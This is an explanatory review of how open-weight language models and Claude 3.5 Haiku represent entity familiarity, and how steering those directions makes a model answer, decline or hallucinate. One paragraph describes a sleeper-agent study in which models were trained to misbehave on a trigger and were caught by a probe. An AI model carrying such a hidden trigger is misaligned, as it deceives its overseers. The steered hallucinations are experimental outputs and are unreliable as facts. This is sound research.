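# Entity-familiarity directions in open-weight language models and their effect on answering or declining

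## Background: how a model's knowledge of an entity is read and edited

A language model can recall facts about some people, films and cities (known entities) but not about others (unknown entities). Its internal activity differs between the two, and a familiarity direction is a vector in that activity that separates them. Researchers have looked for such directions mainly in Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, which are families of open-weight models, meaning that anyone can download and inspect their parameters.

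*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of asking a chat model when the basketball player LeBron James was born, and asking the same about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist. For Brown, the model can invent a birth date, which is a hallucination (fluent text that is false or has no support), or it can decline, perhaps by replying that it has no information about such a player. Familiarity directions may determine which it does.

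### Tokens and the residual stream

All these models are transformers, a type of network that handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token position the model carries a running vector, 4,096 numbers long in Llama 3.1 8B (the "8B" stands for eight billion parameters). Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream. It starts as an embedding, a learned vector for the token itself, and every layer adds its output to it:

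stream after layer L = embedding + sum of all attention and MLP outputs up to layer L

Attention heads carry information from one token's stream to another's. The MLP blocks (multi-layer perceptrons) work on each position separately, and interpretability researchers often credit them with retrieving stored facts. The stream passes information between layers without processing it, and what one layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

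Because everything enters the stream by addition, an experimenter can also add a vector, which the later layers will process along with the rest. Elhage and colleagues also point out that the design gives no special role to the stream's individual coordinates. Rotating the whole space and adjusting the weights to match would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Researchers therefore look for directions, which may involve all 4,096 coordinates. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat the hypothesis that a concept corresponds to one direction as a useful approximation with known counterexamples.

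Most familiarity studies read and edit the residual stream at the entity token, the last token of the name. These models process text from left to right, so in the name "Wilson Brown", the stream at "Wilson" cannot depend on "Brown". The last token is the first point at which the whole name is available.

### Base models, chat models and knowledge abstention

A base model is trained only to predict the next token in a large body of text. Given "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by", it continues with a name, because a name is the probable continuation whether or not the model can recall the right one. Developers then train the base model further on instructions and conversations to produce a chat model (or "instruction-tuned" model).

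Models are explicitly trained to decline in this second stage. Ferrando and colleagues cite the Gemma 2 technical report, in which Google says that, to reduce hallucination, it added data that encourages refusals, and that this improved factuality scores. Meta documented a similar step for Llama 3.1. A chat model therefore has a learned response for questions it cannot answer, and something in its activations has to trigger that response for Wilson Brown but not for LeBron James.

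Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, call the response knowledge abstention. Their definition covers any reply that gives no substantive answer because it expresses uncertainty, claims inability, declines, or rejects the entity or the premise. Ferrando and colleagues call it "knowledge refusal" and count it by searching for stock phrases, such as a statement that the model has no access to real-time information. The two counts can differ because a phrase search might miss a reply that no such player exists, which is abstention under Che and Li's definition.

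Refusing a harmful request differs from declining to answer for lack of knowledge, because a model that refuses to explain how to make a weapon may well be able to recall the answer. Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that a single direction controls refusal of harmful requests in open chat models, but this does not imply that the same direction controls whether a model declines when it lacks knowledge.

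To test which entities the base models knew, Ferrando and colleagues asked them for several attributes of each entity, taken from the database Wikidata. They labelled an entity known if the model got at least two attributes right and unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the cases in between. Some labels will be wrong, because a model can guess an attribute correctly without recalling anything, or miss the listed attributes while recalling others. They accept these errors because they wanted a reasonable separation rather than a perfect one.

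### Reading familiarity from the stream

The simplest tool is a linear probe, a small classifier with one weight for each coordinate of the stream, so its weights w form a direction in the same space. Researchers train it on stream vectors x from labelled entities, adjusting w and a constant c so that w·x + c is positive for one class and negative for the other.

A class-mean difference is the average stream of the unknown entities minus the average stream of the known ones. For example, if each stream had only two numbers, and the known entities averaged (1, 1) and the unknown entities (4, 5), the difference would be (3, 4). Dividing this by its length, 5, gives a direction of length one, d = (0.6, 0.8). A new entity's score is the projection of its stream onto d, computed by multiplying the two coordinate by coordinate and adding the results. An entity at (2, 1) scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1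 = 2.0. This is closer to the known average's score of 1.4 than to the unknown average's 6.4, so the new entity looks familiar.

Studies usually report how well such scores separate the classes as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one. For example, if unknown entities are the positive class and three of them score 4, 3 and 1, while two known entities score 2 and 0, the unknown entity scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores would give 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1.

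A high AUROC shows that a direction separates two groups of activations, but not that the model uses that direction. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on "sleeper agents", models deliberately trained to misbehave when a trigger appears in the prompt. The experimenters built a direction from prompts that need not relate to the misbehaviour, such as the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" followed by yes or no. That direction detected triggered inputs with an AUROC above 0.99. MacDiarmid and colleagues explained that the activations for triggered and untriggered inputs were so far apart that many directions would have separated them. A direction that detects unfamiliar names well may likewise be one of many, and its AUROC does not show which of them affect the later layers.

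### Sparse autoencoders

Unlike probes and class means, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained without labels, using the model's activations on ordinary text, and researchers search it for familiarity afterwards. They use SAEs because they suspect that a model represents far more features than its stream has dimensions, so the features overlap and individual coordinates are hard to interpret. An SAE tries to separate the features by rewriting each stream vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) calls each dictionary entry a latent, to distinguish it from the features the model is thought to have.

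The computation has three steps.

1. The encoder multiplies the stream x by a matrix and adds a bias, which gives one number zⱼ for each latent: z = W_enc x + b_enc.
2. A threshold rule named JumpReLU compares each zⱼ with a threshold θⱼ learned for that latent. If zⱼ is larger, the latent's activation aⱼ equals zⱼ. Otherwise aⱼ is 0.
3. The decoder multiplies each activation by the latent's direction dⱼ, adds up the results, and adds a bias b, which gives x ≈ Σⱼ aⱼdⱼ + b.

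Training penalises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a constant times the number of active latents, so the SAE learns to reconstruct the stream accurately with few active latents. In a toy example, three latents have directions (0.6, 0.8), (1, 0) and (0, 1), each with a threshold of 0.5, and the decoder has no bias. If the encoder gives 5, 1 and 0.3 for the stream (4, 4), the threshold sets the 0.3 to zero, and the decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) + 1 × (1, 0) = (4, 4).

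Some SAEs replace the thresholds with a Top-k rule, which keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) notes as a drawback that a latent can stay inactive merely because others are stronger. This can lower counts of how often a latent fires on unknown names.

A latent is learned in training and may not match a single concept. Barez et al. list the usual failures. Several latents may duplicate one another, a general latent may fail to activate where a more specific one has absorbed its direction, and training again with a different random seed may produce different latents. He et al. inspected a sample of latents from their own dictionaries by hand and could not interpret about 10% of them. A search for the latent that best separates known from unknown entities therefore finds only the best one in a particular dictionary. If familiarity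 is spread over several latents, testing that one can show a weak effect even when the concept strongly influences the model's behavior.

### Steering and ablation

Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the stream while the model runs:

x_new = x + αdⱼ

In the class-mean example, the entity at (2, 1) has a projection of 2 onto the unit direction d = (0.6, 0.8). With α = 5, the edited stream is (2, 1) + (3, 4) = (5, 5), and its projection rises to 7, a little above the unknown average of 6.4. With α = 20, the edited stream is (14, 17) and its projection is 22. No entity in the toy data comes near that value, so it lies outside the direction's natural range, which is the range of values that occur on unedited inputs. α can be large in real experiments too. Ferrando and colleagues steered the Gemma latents with vectors about twice as long as the stream itself.

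An SAE latent's encoder, which measures the latent, and its decoder direction, which an experimenter adds, are separate sets of numbers, so adding five units along dⱼ does not necessarily raise the latent's reading by five. For one Gemma latent, Che and Li had to add about 3.5 units along the decoder direction to change the reading before the threshold by one unit.

Directional ablation removes whatever lies along the direction. For a direction of length one,

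x_new = x − (d·x)d

In the toy case, this gives (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6), whose projection is zero. Known entities average 1.4 in the example and unknown ones 6.4, so ablation moves the stream to a point typical of neither. Che and Li also use a more general edit, x_new = x + (q − d·x)d, which is ablation when q = 0 but can set the projection to any chosen value q, such as a class average or the value observed on another prompt.

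An edit's effect depends on where it is made as much as on its size. An experimenter can ablate a direction at one token in one layer, or at every token and layer. The wider edit gives later layers less opportunity to restore the information. Ferrando and colleagues also used a permanent form of ablation, weight orthogonalization, which changes every matrix that writes to the residual stream so that none can write along the direction.

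### Public SAE collections

Few groups have the computing power and storage to train SAEs for a whole model. Lieberum and colleagues used more than a fifth of the computing power used to train GPT-3, and stored about 20 pebibytes of activations, to produce the more than 400 SAEs in the main Gemma Scope release. Most familiarity studies therefore use SAEs that others have published. Gemma Scope and Llama Scope both came out in 2024. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes a second collection from Google, and *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes one from Alibaba. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds SAEs for the chat versions of Qwen3.

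| Collection | Models and layers | Source of the training activations | Sparsity rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, every layer; 27B, three layers | Base models, plus three layers of the 9B chat model | JumpReLU |
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B, every layer | Base model | Top-k, converted to JumpReLU after training |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 from 270M to 27B, every layer | Base models, with further training on chat models for a second set | JumpReLU |
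| Qwen-Scope | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, every layer | Base models, except Qwen3.5-27B (chat) | Top-k |
| Qwen3 chat SAEs | Qwen3 chat models, every layer | Chat models | JumpReLU |

Gemma Scope has no SAEs for the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, and Llama Scope has none for the chat version of Llama, so researchers who use these collections to study abstention in those models have to use SAEs trained on the base models. The evidence that this works is fairly good on average. Lieberum et al. generated 1,024 responses with the Gemma 2 9B chat model and replaced the model's activations with SAE reconstructions. Base-model SAEs worsened next-token predictions only slightly more than SAEs trained on the chat model did. He et al. ran a similar test on the Llama chat model with 4,000 chat histories and found no significant degradation except at the last layer.

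Averages over ordinary chat could still hide a gap that matters for abstention. Lieberum and colleagues found that the base SAEs looked worse when measured by how much of the chat model's activity their reconstructions missed. They suggest that chat training mostly re-weights old features and adds some new ones that have little effect on the typical next token. A feature for declining to answer could be among the new ones, since it would matter on only a small share of prompts. It is therefore reasonable to look for name recognition in a base-model dictionary, but riskier to look there for the decision to abstain.

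### Tracking, changing and using

There are three different claims one can make about a familiarity direction: that it tracks whether a model recognizes an entity, that editing it changes whether the model answers or declines, and that the model ordinarily relies on it to make that choice. A direction can track familiarity without affecting the model's behavior, and editing a direction can change behavior even if the model doesn't ordinarily rely on it. Much of the disagreement about these directions comes from treating evidence for one claim as evidence for another.

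Probes and AUROC can show that a direction tracks familiarity, meaning that its value differs reliably between known and unknown entities. Steering tests whether the direction can change behaviour, by adding or removing it and checking whether the model abstains more or less often. Barez and colleagues accept successful steering as evidence of causal influence but not as an explanation of the mechanism, because the added vector may affect several features at once or work through pathways largely unrelated to those the model normally uses. This concern grows as the edit moves activations outside their natural range.

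The claim that a model itself uses the direction means that its ordinary abstentions depend on the values the direction ordinarily takes. Che and Li test this by copying values between matched prompts about known and unknown entities and measuring how much of the natural difference in abstention this reproduces. They also distinguish whether the natural value is enough to produce the behaviour from whether the behaviour goes away without it. A direction can pass one test and fail the other. For instance, if two components carry the same information, removing either one may leave the model's answers unchanged even though it normally uses both.

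## The circuit reported in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small, closed commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They traced what happens inside the model when it declines to answer a question about an unknown person and when it answers the same question about a famous athlete. They concluded that the model declines by default and that recognising an entity suppresses this default. They present the result as corroborating what Ferrando and colleagues found in Gemma, and as adding the circuit, the chain of features through which familiarity affects the reply.

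### Transcoders and attribution graphs

An SAE describes the residual stream at one point in the model. To follow the influence of one feature on another, researchers also have to get past the MLP blocks, whose neurons are hard to interpret. A transcoder imitates an MLP block: it reads the block's input and tries to reproduce its output with a small number of active features. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the version used on Claude, a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the stream at one layer, through the same kind of encoder and threshold as an SAE latent, and can write to the MLP output of that layer and of every later one:

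estimated MLP output at layer L = sum of the contributions to L from active features at layers 1 to L

The transcoder for Claude had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token, and its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%. Anthropic trained it on a mixture of pretraining and fine-tuning data, whereas most public SAEs for open models come from base models. This difference could matter here because Lindsey and colleagues, when studying harmful requests, found very few refusal features in dictionaries trained on pretraining data alone.

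An attribution graph covers one prompt and one output token. It records how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output. Each contribution is the feature's activation multiplied by a connection weight. The experimenters fix the attention patterns and the scaling factors that normalise the stream at their values on that prompt. The contributions to a feature then add up, and the feature becomes active if the total exceeds its threshold.

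Lindsey and colleagues propose a circuit in which, roughly, the chat format and an unfamiliar name both push a feature that promotes declining towards activation, while recognition of a famous name suppresses it. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the feature has a threshold of 1. If the chat format contributes 3 and an unfamiliar name contributes 2, the total is 5 and the feature is active. If the name is famous, the 2 disappears and recognition might contribute −4, so the total is −1 and the feature stays off.

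The graph describes the transcoder's approximation of Claude, which may work differently from Claude itself. "Error nodes" represent what the transcoder failed to reconstruct, and nobody can interpret them or trace where they come from. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat each graph as a hypothesis and test it by editing features in Claude itself. They also prune the graphs heavily and sort related features by hand into named groups, such as "can't answer". They chose the groups and labels before measuring the effects of the edits.

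### Michael Batkin and Michael Jordan

Lindsey and colleagues first gave Claude the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" to complete, with no chat formatting. Claude continued with "pickleball". When they asked in a chat which sport Batkin plays and told it to answer in one word, it apologised and said that it could find no definitive record of a sports figure by that name.

The researchers then computed the attribution graph for the first token of the apology. Features related to sports pushed Claude towards naming a sport, but a parallel pathway centred on a group of "can't answer" features outweighed them. In other text, these "can't answer" features are active when the assistant questions the premise of a request or says it has too little information.

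Two sets of features activated the "can't answer" group. The first set is active on chat-formatted prompts in general, which led Lindsey and colleagues to suggest that the "can't answer" group is on by default for any chat prompt. The second set, the "unknown name" features, received input from the tokens of Batkin's name and from a generic feature for first names. This suggested a second default, that Claude treats any name as unfamiliar until something indicates otherwise.

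Lindsey and colleagues labeled these features "unknown name" based on their place in the circuit. The features are active on last names quite consistently, so an experimenter who looked only at the text that activates them might have called them last-name features.

On the Michael Jordan prompt, Claude answered "Basketball". The "unknown name" and "can't answer" groups were each at 10% or less of their level on the Batkin prompt. The graph showed that the "can't answer" features were inhibited by features specific to Jordan and by a group of "known answer" and "known entity" features, which are active when someone asks the assistant about things it probably knows. The Jordan features also activated this second group, so recognition could suppress declining both directly and through a more general signal.

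Attribution graphs show only active features, so the Jordan graph alone would not have shown which features were suppressed. Lindsey and colleagues had to find the "can't answer" features on the Batkin prompt and then look for what suppressed them on the Jordan prompt.

### What happened when the researchers edited the features

Lindsey and colleagues steered the three groups on both prompts. Each steering factor is a multiple of a natural activation. Transcoder activations cannot fall below zero, so a negative factor pushes a group outside its natural range instead of just switching it off. Claude tends to open its apologies with "I", so the probability of "I" as the first token is a convenient measure of declining. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports the following results.

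| Prompt | Group steered | Factor | Most likely outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batkin | None | – | "I" 99.7% |
| Batkin | Known answer | 5 | Chess 51%, tennis 14%, hockey 9%, "I" 9% |
| Batkin | Can't answer | −10 | Chess 39%, tennis 11.5%, hockey 7% |
| Batkin | Unknown name | −20 | Chess 88%, "I" 1% |
| Jordan | None | – | Basketball 99.9% |
| Jordan | Known answer | −20 | 91% on a start that leads to words such as "Hypothetical", "Playoffs" and "Underspecified" |
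| Jordan | Can't answer | 20 | "I" 54%, basketball 34%, "None" 11% |
| Jordan | Unknown name | 20 | Basketball 99% |

All three edits on the Batkin prompt had the effect expected from the circuit, and Claude made up a sport for Batkin. The Jordan results are more mixed. Activating the "can't answer" group made an apology the most likely reply, although basketball still had a third of the probability even at a factor of 20. Inhibiting the "known answer" group removed the correct answer without bringing back the usual apology. The replies instead included "Underspecified", which might count as abstention under Che and Li's definition, and "Playoffs", which is a wrong answer.

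The result in the last row was unexpected. If unfamiliar names drive the "can't answer" features, activating the "unknown name" group strongly enough should make Claude decline, but it didn't. The "can't answer" group stayed at 8% of its level on the Batkin prompt, and Lindsey and colleagues report that stronger steering broke the model before it produced a refusal. They cite this as a failure of mechanistic faithfulness, in which a transcoder reproduces the MLP outputs through a different mechanism from the model's own.

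Attention may offer another explanation. The "unknown name" features are active on the name, but the reply begins several tokens later, so attention heads have to carry their influence forward. The steering method that Ameisen and colleagues describe keeps attention patterns as they were on the unedited prompt. If Claude's attention on the Jordan prompt doesn't carry this signal to the reply, the edit would have little effect however strong it was. The March 2025 graphs could not show how attention patterns arise. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later presented a method for explaining them.

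The large factors are also a problem for the successful edits. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that they needed strengths that were high compared with the natural activations, and they take this to mean that their features and connections capture only part of the mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues likewise report that, across their experiments, setting a feature to zero often changes the output too little, so they set it to a negative multiple. They suspect that the features do play the expected roles and that each edit reaches only part of the mechanism. That may be right, but with factors as high as 20, the table is better evidence that these groups can control the reply than that they do so at their ordinary values.

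Lindsey and colleagues also measured how steering one group changed the others. For instance, activating the "known answer" group on the Batkin prompt cut the other two to about a third of their original level or less. This is weak evidence for the inhibitory links because, as Ameisen and colleagues explain, with this editing method a change to one feature is almost bound to have the direct effect on the next feature that the graph predicts. Effects further along are more informative, especially changes in the words Claude produces.

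### A hallucination that nobody induced

The edited replies about Batkin are artificial hallucinations. To find a natural one, Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher. Claude named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. When they asked for a paper by Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, Claude said it could not confidently name one.

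On the Batson prompt, the "can't answer" features were active, with input from the chat-format features and from two features that seemed to represent unknown names. The "known answer" features found on the Jordan prompt were all inactive. When the experimenters activated them at a factor of 5, Claude described Batson as a researcher who had written several papers but still would not give a title. At a factor of 15, Claude called him an author of books and credited him with "The Batson Principle", a work on ethical decisions in business.

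Karpathy's name activated several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features, but more weakly than Jordan's did. Lindsey and colleagues infer that Claude recognised the name, that this suppressed the "can't answer" features, and that Claude then had to produce a plausible title. To test this, they inhibited the "known answer" group. The "unknown name" and "can't answer" groups became more active, and with enough inhibition Claude declined to answer. In its apology, Claude praised Karpathy's "numerous influential papers" and asked which area the user was interested in, rather than claiming not to know who he was.

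This example doesn't fit the explanation neatly, because Claude could recall a paper by Karpathy. In one of the completions printed for this prompt, it names the ImageNet paper, corrects itself, and then cites "Deep Visual-Semantic Alignments for Generating Image Descriptions", which Karpathy did co-write. The first answer was still false, but the error may have come from failing to retrieve the right title rather than from a mistaken signal that Claude knew one.

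The "known answer" signal was also weak. In the printed activations, the "known answer" group reached at most 16% on the Karpathy prompt, compared with 28% on the Batkin prompt, where Claude declined. The two questions differ, and the scales may not be strictly comparable. Still, if the general "known answer" signal was no stronger for Karpathy than for Batkin, something else probably helped suppress the "can't answer" features. Features specific to Karpathy could have done so directly, as the Jordan features did in the other graph.

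Anthropic's public summary, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), says such misfires can occur when Claude recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person. This simplifies the Karpathy case, since Claude knew enough about him to choose a paper from the right field. Lindsey and colleagues leave open whether the circuit reflects real knowledge of what the model knows or only a guess based on how familiar the entity is.

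### Five claims to test separately

The account combines several claims, and a different model could satisfy some of them without the others.

1. The model has features that mark entities as familiar or unfamiliar.
2. Something drives the model to abstain by default, before it has any evidence about the particular entity.
3. Familiarity inhibits that drive.
4. The "can't answer" features produce the decline.
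5. Some hallucinations are misfires, in which familiarity inhibits the drive although the model cannot recall the fact.

A model could, for example, answer by default and decline only when it detects an unfamiliar name. Claims 1 and 4 would then be true and claim 2 would be false. Most of the steering results in the table would look the same, because activating a "can't answer" feature produces an apology whether or not the feature is on by default.

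Claim 4 has the best support in Claude, because steering the "can't answer" group changed the reply in both directions. Claim 1 fits the activations on all four names and agrees with the earlier work on Gemma, but the features need careful interpretation, because Lindsey and colleagues describe the "known answer" features as quite general and not limited to recognising names. A feature for "I have heard of this person" and a feature for "I can answer this question" would respond in the same way to a question about Michael Jordan's sport, but differently to one about Karpathy's papers.

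The best evidence for claim 3 is that activating the "known answer" group made Claude name a sport for Batkin. The reverse edit on the Jordan prompt gave a less clear result. The only evidence for claim 5 is the Karpathy example.

Claim 2 led to the study's most surprising conclusion but has the least experimental support. It depends on connections in the graphs from the chat-format features to the "can't answer" group. The published edits to these prompts steer the "known answer", "unknown name" and "can't answer" groups, but not the chat-format features. Inhibiting the "unknown name" group nearly eliminated the apology for Batkin. But a factor of −20 pushes against the "can't answer" features as well as removing their support, so the result cannot show whether the chat format alone would have kept them active.

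The nearest test is in another part of the study, where Claude refused to write an advertisement for cleaning with a mixture of bleach and ammonia. Inhibiting the chat-format features replaced the standard refusal with a safety warning. This shows that the chat format can contribute to a refusal, but Claude refused here because the request was harmful, not because it lacked knowledge.

Lindsey and colleagues say that their results concern specific examples and that other mechanisms probably operate alongside the ones they found. Their method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they call the published cases a biased sample. Their evidence on entity recognition comes from questions about four people, and they don't estimate how often the same circuit operates on other names. In its summary, Anthropic omits most of these caveats and states that refusal is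 Claude's default behaviour, produced by a circuit that is on for "any given question".

Outside researchers cannot settle the matter by running more names through Claude 3.5 Haiku, because Anthropic has not released the model's weights. They can look for the same five properties in open models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software for drawing attribution graphs of those models, which has been public since May 2025.

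## The case that familiarity features decide whether Gemma and Llama answer

Ferrando and colleagues argue that a few latents in Gemma and Llama indicate whether the model can recall facts about an entity, whatever its type, and that these latents affect whether the chat models answer. They released their study in November 2024, four months before Anthropic published the Claude circuit, and presented it at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2025. Later studies of open models mostly build on their result or dispute it.

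The latents separate known from unknown entities across four quite different types of entity. Adding the unknown-entity direction makes the chat version of Gemma 2 2B decline almost every question, and deleting that direction from the model's weights makes it decline far less often. In terms of the five claims about Claude, these results are evidence that familiarity features exist and can influence declining. The study did not test whether Gemma declines by default.

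### The entities and their labels

The dataset contains almost 35,000 entities from Wikidata.

| Type | Entities | Attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Basketball players | 7,487 | Birthplace, birth date, teams |
| Films | 10,895 | Director, screenwriter, release date, genre, duration, cast |
| Cities | 7,904 | Country, population, elevation, coordinates |
| Songs | 8,448 | Artist, album, publication year, genre |

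For each attribute, the researchers gave the base model an unfinished sentence such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by" and compared its continuation with Wikidata, using a string match that allows small differences in spelling. They labeled an entity known if the model completed at least two attributes correctly and unknown if it completed none correctly. The labels therefore depend on the model, and a film labeled known for Gemma 2 9B may be labeled unknown for Gemma 2 2B. The researchers split the entities into a training set for finding latents (50%), a validation set for choosing settings (10%), and a test set (40%).

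The rule is stricter for some types than for others because the number of attributes varies. A model that knows nothing about an entity but guesses each attribute correctly one time in five would get two or more right about 10% of the time with three attributes, as for players, and about 34% of the time with six, as for films. These figures are only illustrative, since a model can guess that a film is a drama much more easily than it can guess a birth date. But they suggest that the "known" films include more lucky guesses than the "known" players.

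Random errors like these would make the two classes harder to separate and a good latent look worse, so they don't weaken the main result. A more serious problem is that the unknown entities are mostly real but obscure, so their names probably appear less often in the training data. A latent that tracked only how often the model had seen a name would separate the two groups well, even if it carried no information about whether the model could recall any facts. The same question came up about Claude in the Karpathy example.

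### How the researchers chose the latents

The researchers ran the base model on prompts about these entities and recorded which latents were active at the entity token, in every layer. For each latent they computed two firing rates:

f_known = known-entity prompts on which the latent is active / all known-entity prompts

f_unknown = unknown-entity prompts on which the latent is active / all unknown-entity prompts

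The separation score for unknown entities is the difference between them:

s_unknown = f_unknown − f_known

The score for known entities, s_known, is the same difference with the sign reversed. A latent that is active on every unknown entity and no known one has an s_unknown of 1, and one that is equally common in both groups scores 0. If you treat the latent as a detector of unknown entities, s_unknown is its hit rate minus its false alarm rate. The score doesn't measure how strongly the latent activates, so a latent that is always active but much stronger on unknown entities would also score 0. For an on/off detector, the AUROC equals (1 + s_unknown) / 2, so a score of 0.4 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.7.

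Ferrando and colleagues wanted latents that work for entities in general, so they scored each latent separately on the four types and kept the lowest of the four scores. They also excluded any latent that was active on more than 2% of random tokens from the Pile, a large collection of text, because such a latent probably responds to something much broader than entities. From the rest, they picked the latent with the highest worst-case score in any layer:

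unknown-entity latent = the latent with the largest value of (minimum of s_unknown over the four types)

They chose the known-entity latent in the same way, using s_known.

As an example with invented counts, suppose latent B is active on 20 of 200 known players and 120 of 200 unknown ones. Its firing rates are 0.10 and 0.60, so its score for players is the difference, 0.50. The table gives invented scores for B and two competing latents.

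| Latent (invented) | Players | Films | Cities | Songs | Lowest score | Active on random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.3% |
| B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.5% |
| C | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 9% |

The rule selects latent B. Latent A has a higher average (0.55 against B's 0.46) but is almost useless for songs. Latent C has the best worst case, but the filter removes it because it fires on 9% of random tokens.

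In Gemma 2 2B, the scores of the best latents rise through the early layers, peak at around layer 9, and then level off. The best worst-case score also rises towards the middle of the model. Ferrando and colleagues interpret this as a hierarchy, with specialised, less accurate latents in the early layers and better latents that work for every entity type in the middle layers. Che and Li identify the two latents that Ferrando and colleagues steered with as L13/7957 (known) and L15/11898 (unknown), where the first number is the layer and the second is the latent's position in the dictionary.

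In the published examples, a small change to a name can change which latent is active. The known-entity latent is active on "Michael Jordan" and the unknown-entity latent on "Michael Joordan". The same happens with "12 Angry Men" and "20 Angry Men", and with the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine" and the invented "Turquoise Submarine". Ferrando and colleagues also tried sentences about companies, landmarks and invented fantasy places, which they had not used to select the latents, and took the activations as a sign that both latents are highly general.

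### New songs and predictable words

Using entities that the model could not have learned about avoids the problem of noisy labels. The researchers collected 283 titles of songs released after August 2024, which they give as the models' knowledge cutoff, and counted how often each latent fired.

| Model | Unknown-entity latent active | Known-entity latent active |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76% | 13.4% |
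| Gemma 2 2B | 53% | 6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 55% | 22% |

The pattern is in the expected direction in all three models but is far from perfect. In Gemma 2 2B, the unknown-entity latent did not activate on almost half the songs, so its inactivity doesn't imply that the model knows a song. Some of these cases may not be errors, because new songs often reuse old titles or common phrases, and Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that some titles may appear in the training data.

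The researchers also tested a simpler explanation for the latents, which they call the token likelihood hypothesis. The last word of a famous title is easier to predict from the words before it than the last word of an obscure one, so the latents might respond to how predictable a token is rather than to whether the model knows the entity. To test this, the researchers ran the models on ordinary web text and correlated each latent's activation with the probability the model had given to the token. The correlations were all below 0.07, and the researchers concluded that predictability alone could not explain the latents.

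This is more convincing for one latent than for the other. A latent that is rarely active can't correlate strongly with anything that varies across all tokens. If it is active on a fraction q of tokens, and those tokens are D standard deviations more predictable than the average token, then treating the latent as on or off gives

correlation = D × √(q / (1 − q))

Gemma 2 2B's known-entity latent fires on 0.6% of tokens and has a correlation of 0.067. Solving for D gives nearly 0.9, so the tokens it fires on are much more predictable than average. You would expect this of famous names, but the token likelihood hypothesis also predicts it, so the test doesn't rule out that hypothesis for this latent.

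The unknown-entity latents do better, since the hypothesis predicts a negative correlation but the measured value is zero to three decimal places in Gemma 2 2B and slightly positive (0.047) in Llama. Ferrando and colleagues do mention a modest tendency for these latents to fire on less predictable tokens. A sharper test would compare known and unknown names whose last tokens are equally predictable.

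The abstract in the ICLR listing states that the result "shows that models can have self-knowledge", while the final paper says it suggests that they might. The weaker wording fits the evidence better. The paper also notes that this kind of awareness may be specific to recalling facts and need not imply other kinds of self-knowledge.

### Steering the chat model

To test whether the latents studied in base models also affect abstention, Ferrando and colleagues used the chat version of Gemma 2 2B and rewrote the unfinished sentences as questions, such as "Who directed the movie 12 Angry Men?" They took 100 questions about unknown entities from the test set, steered the model on each, and searched the replies for stock phrases used to decline.

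They added the latent's direction at the entity token and at the tokens that close the user's turn. Using the validation set, they chose values between 400 and 550 for the steering coefficient α, around twice the length of the residual stream at those layers. If the added vector is roughly at right angles to the stream, the result is √(1² + 2²) ≈ 2.2 times as long as before. Later layers rescale the stream to a standard length before they use it, so its original contents, including the information about the entity, reach them at about 45% of their former strength.

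A model might decline simply because an edit has obscured the name. To control for this, the researchers also added each of ten random latents at the same layer with the same coefficient. These edits dilute the original contents of the residual stream about as much, but their directions were not selected for familiarity.

Without steering, Gemma 2 2B declined some of the questions in each of the four categories. Steering with the unknown-entity latent made it decline almost 100% of them in every category, while steering with the known-entity latent lowered the rate only slightly. Ferrando and colleagues plot these rates beside the mean and spread for the random latents, but don't give the numbers. Che and Li repeated the unknown-entity steering at α = 400 on 400 questions. The original phrase search counted 369 abstentions, up from 130, but a stricter judge counted 316.

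When asked where LeBron James was born, the unedited model answers Akron, Ohio. After steering with the unknown-entity latent, it replies that it can't provide real-time information, including birthplaces. Steering with the known-entity latent has the opposite effect. The unedited model declines to give a birth date for Wilson Brown, the nonexistent player, but the steered model describes him as a professional baseball player and gives a date in August 1994. Similarly, when Anthropic's researchers activated the "known answer" features in Claude, it made up a sport for Michael Batkin.

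One appendix shows how the reply changes with α for a single unknown player, Leo Barnhorst, when the user asks where he was born.

| α | Reply from Gemma 2 2B (chat) |
|---|---|
| 0 | Berlin, Germany |
| 100 | Germany |
| 200 and 300 | Has no access to real-time information |
| 400 | Couldn't find any information about the player |
| 500 | Believes the user means Leo Barnhorst, "a professional soccer player" |
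| 600 | Unable to give details about the birthplace |
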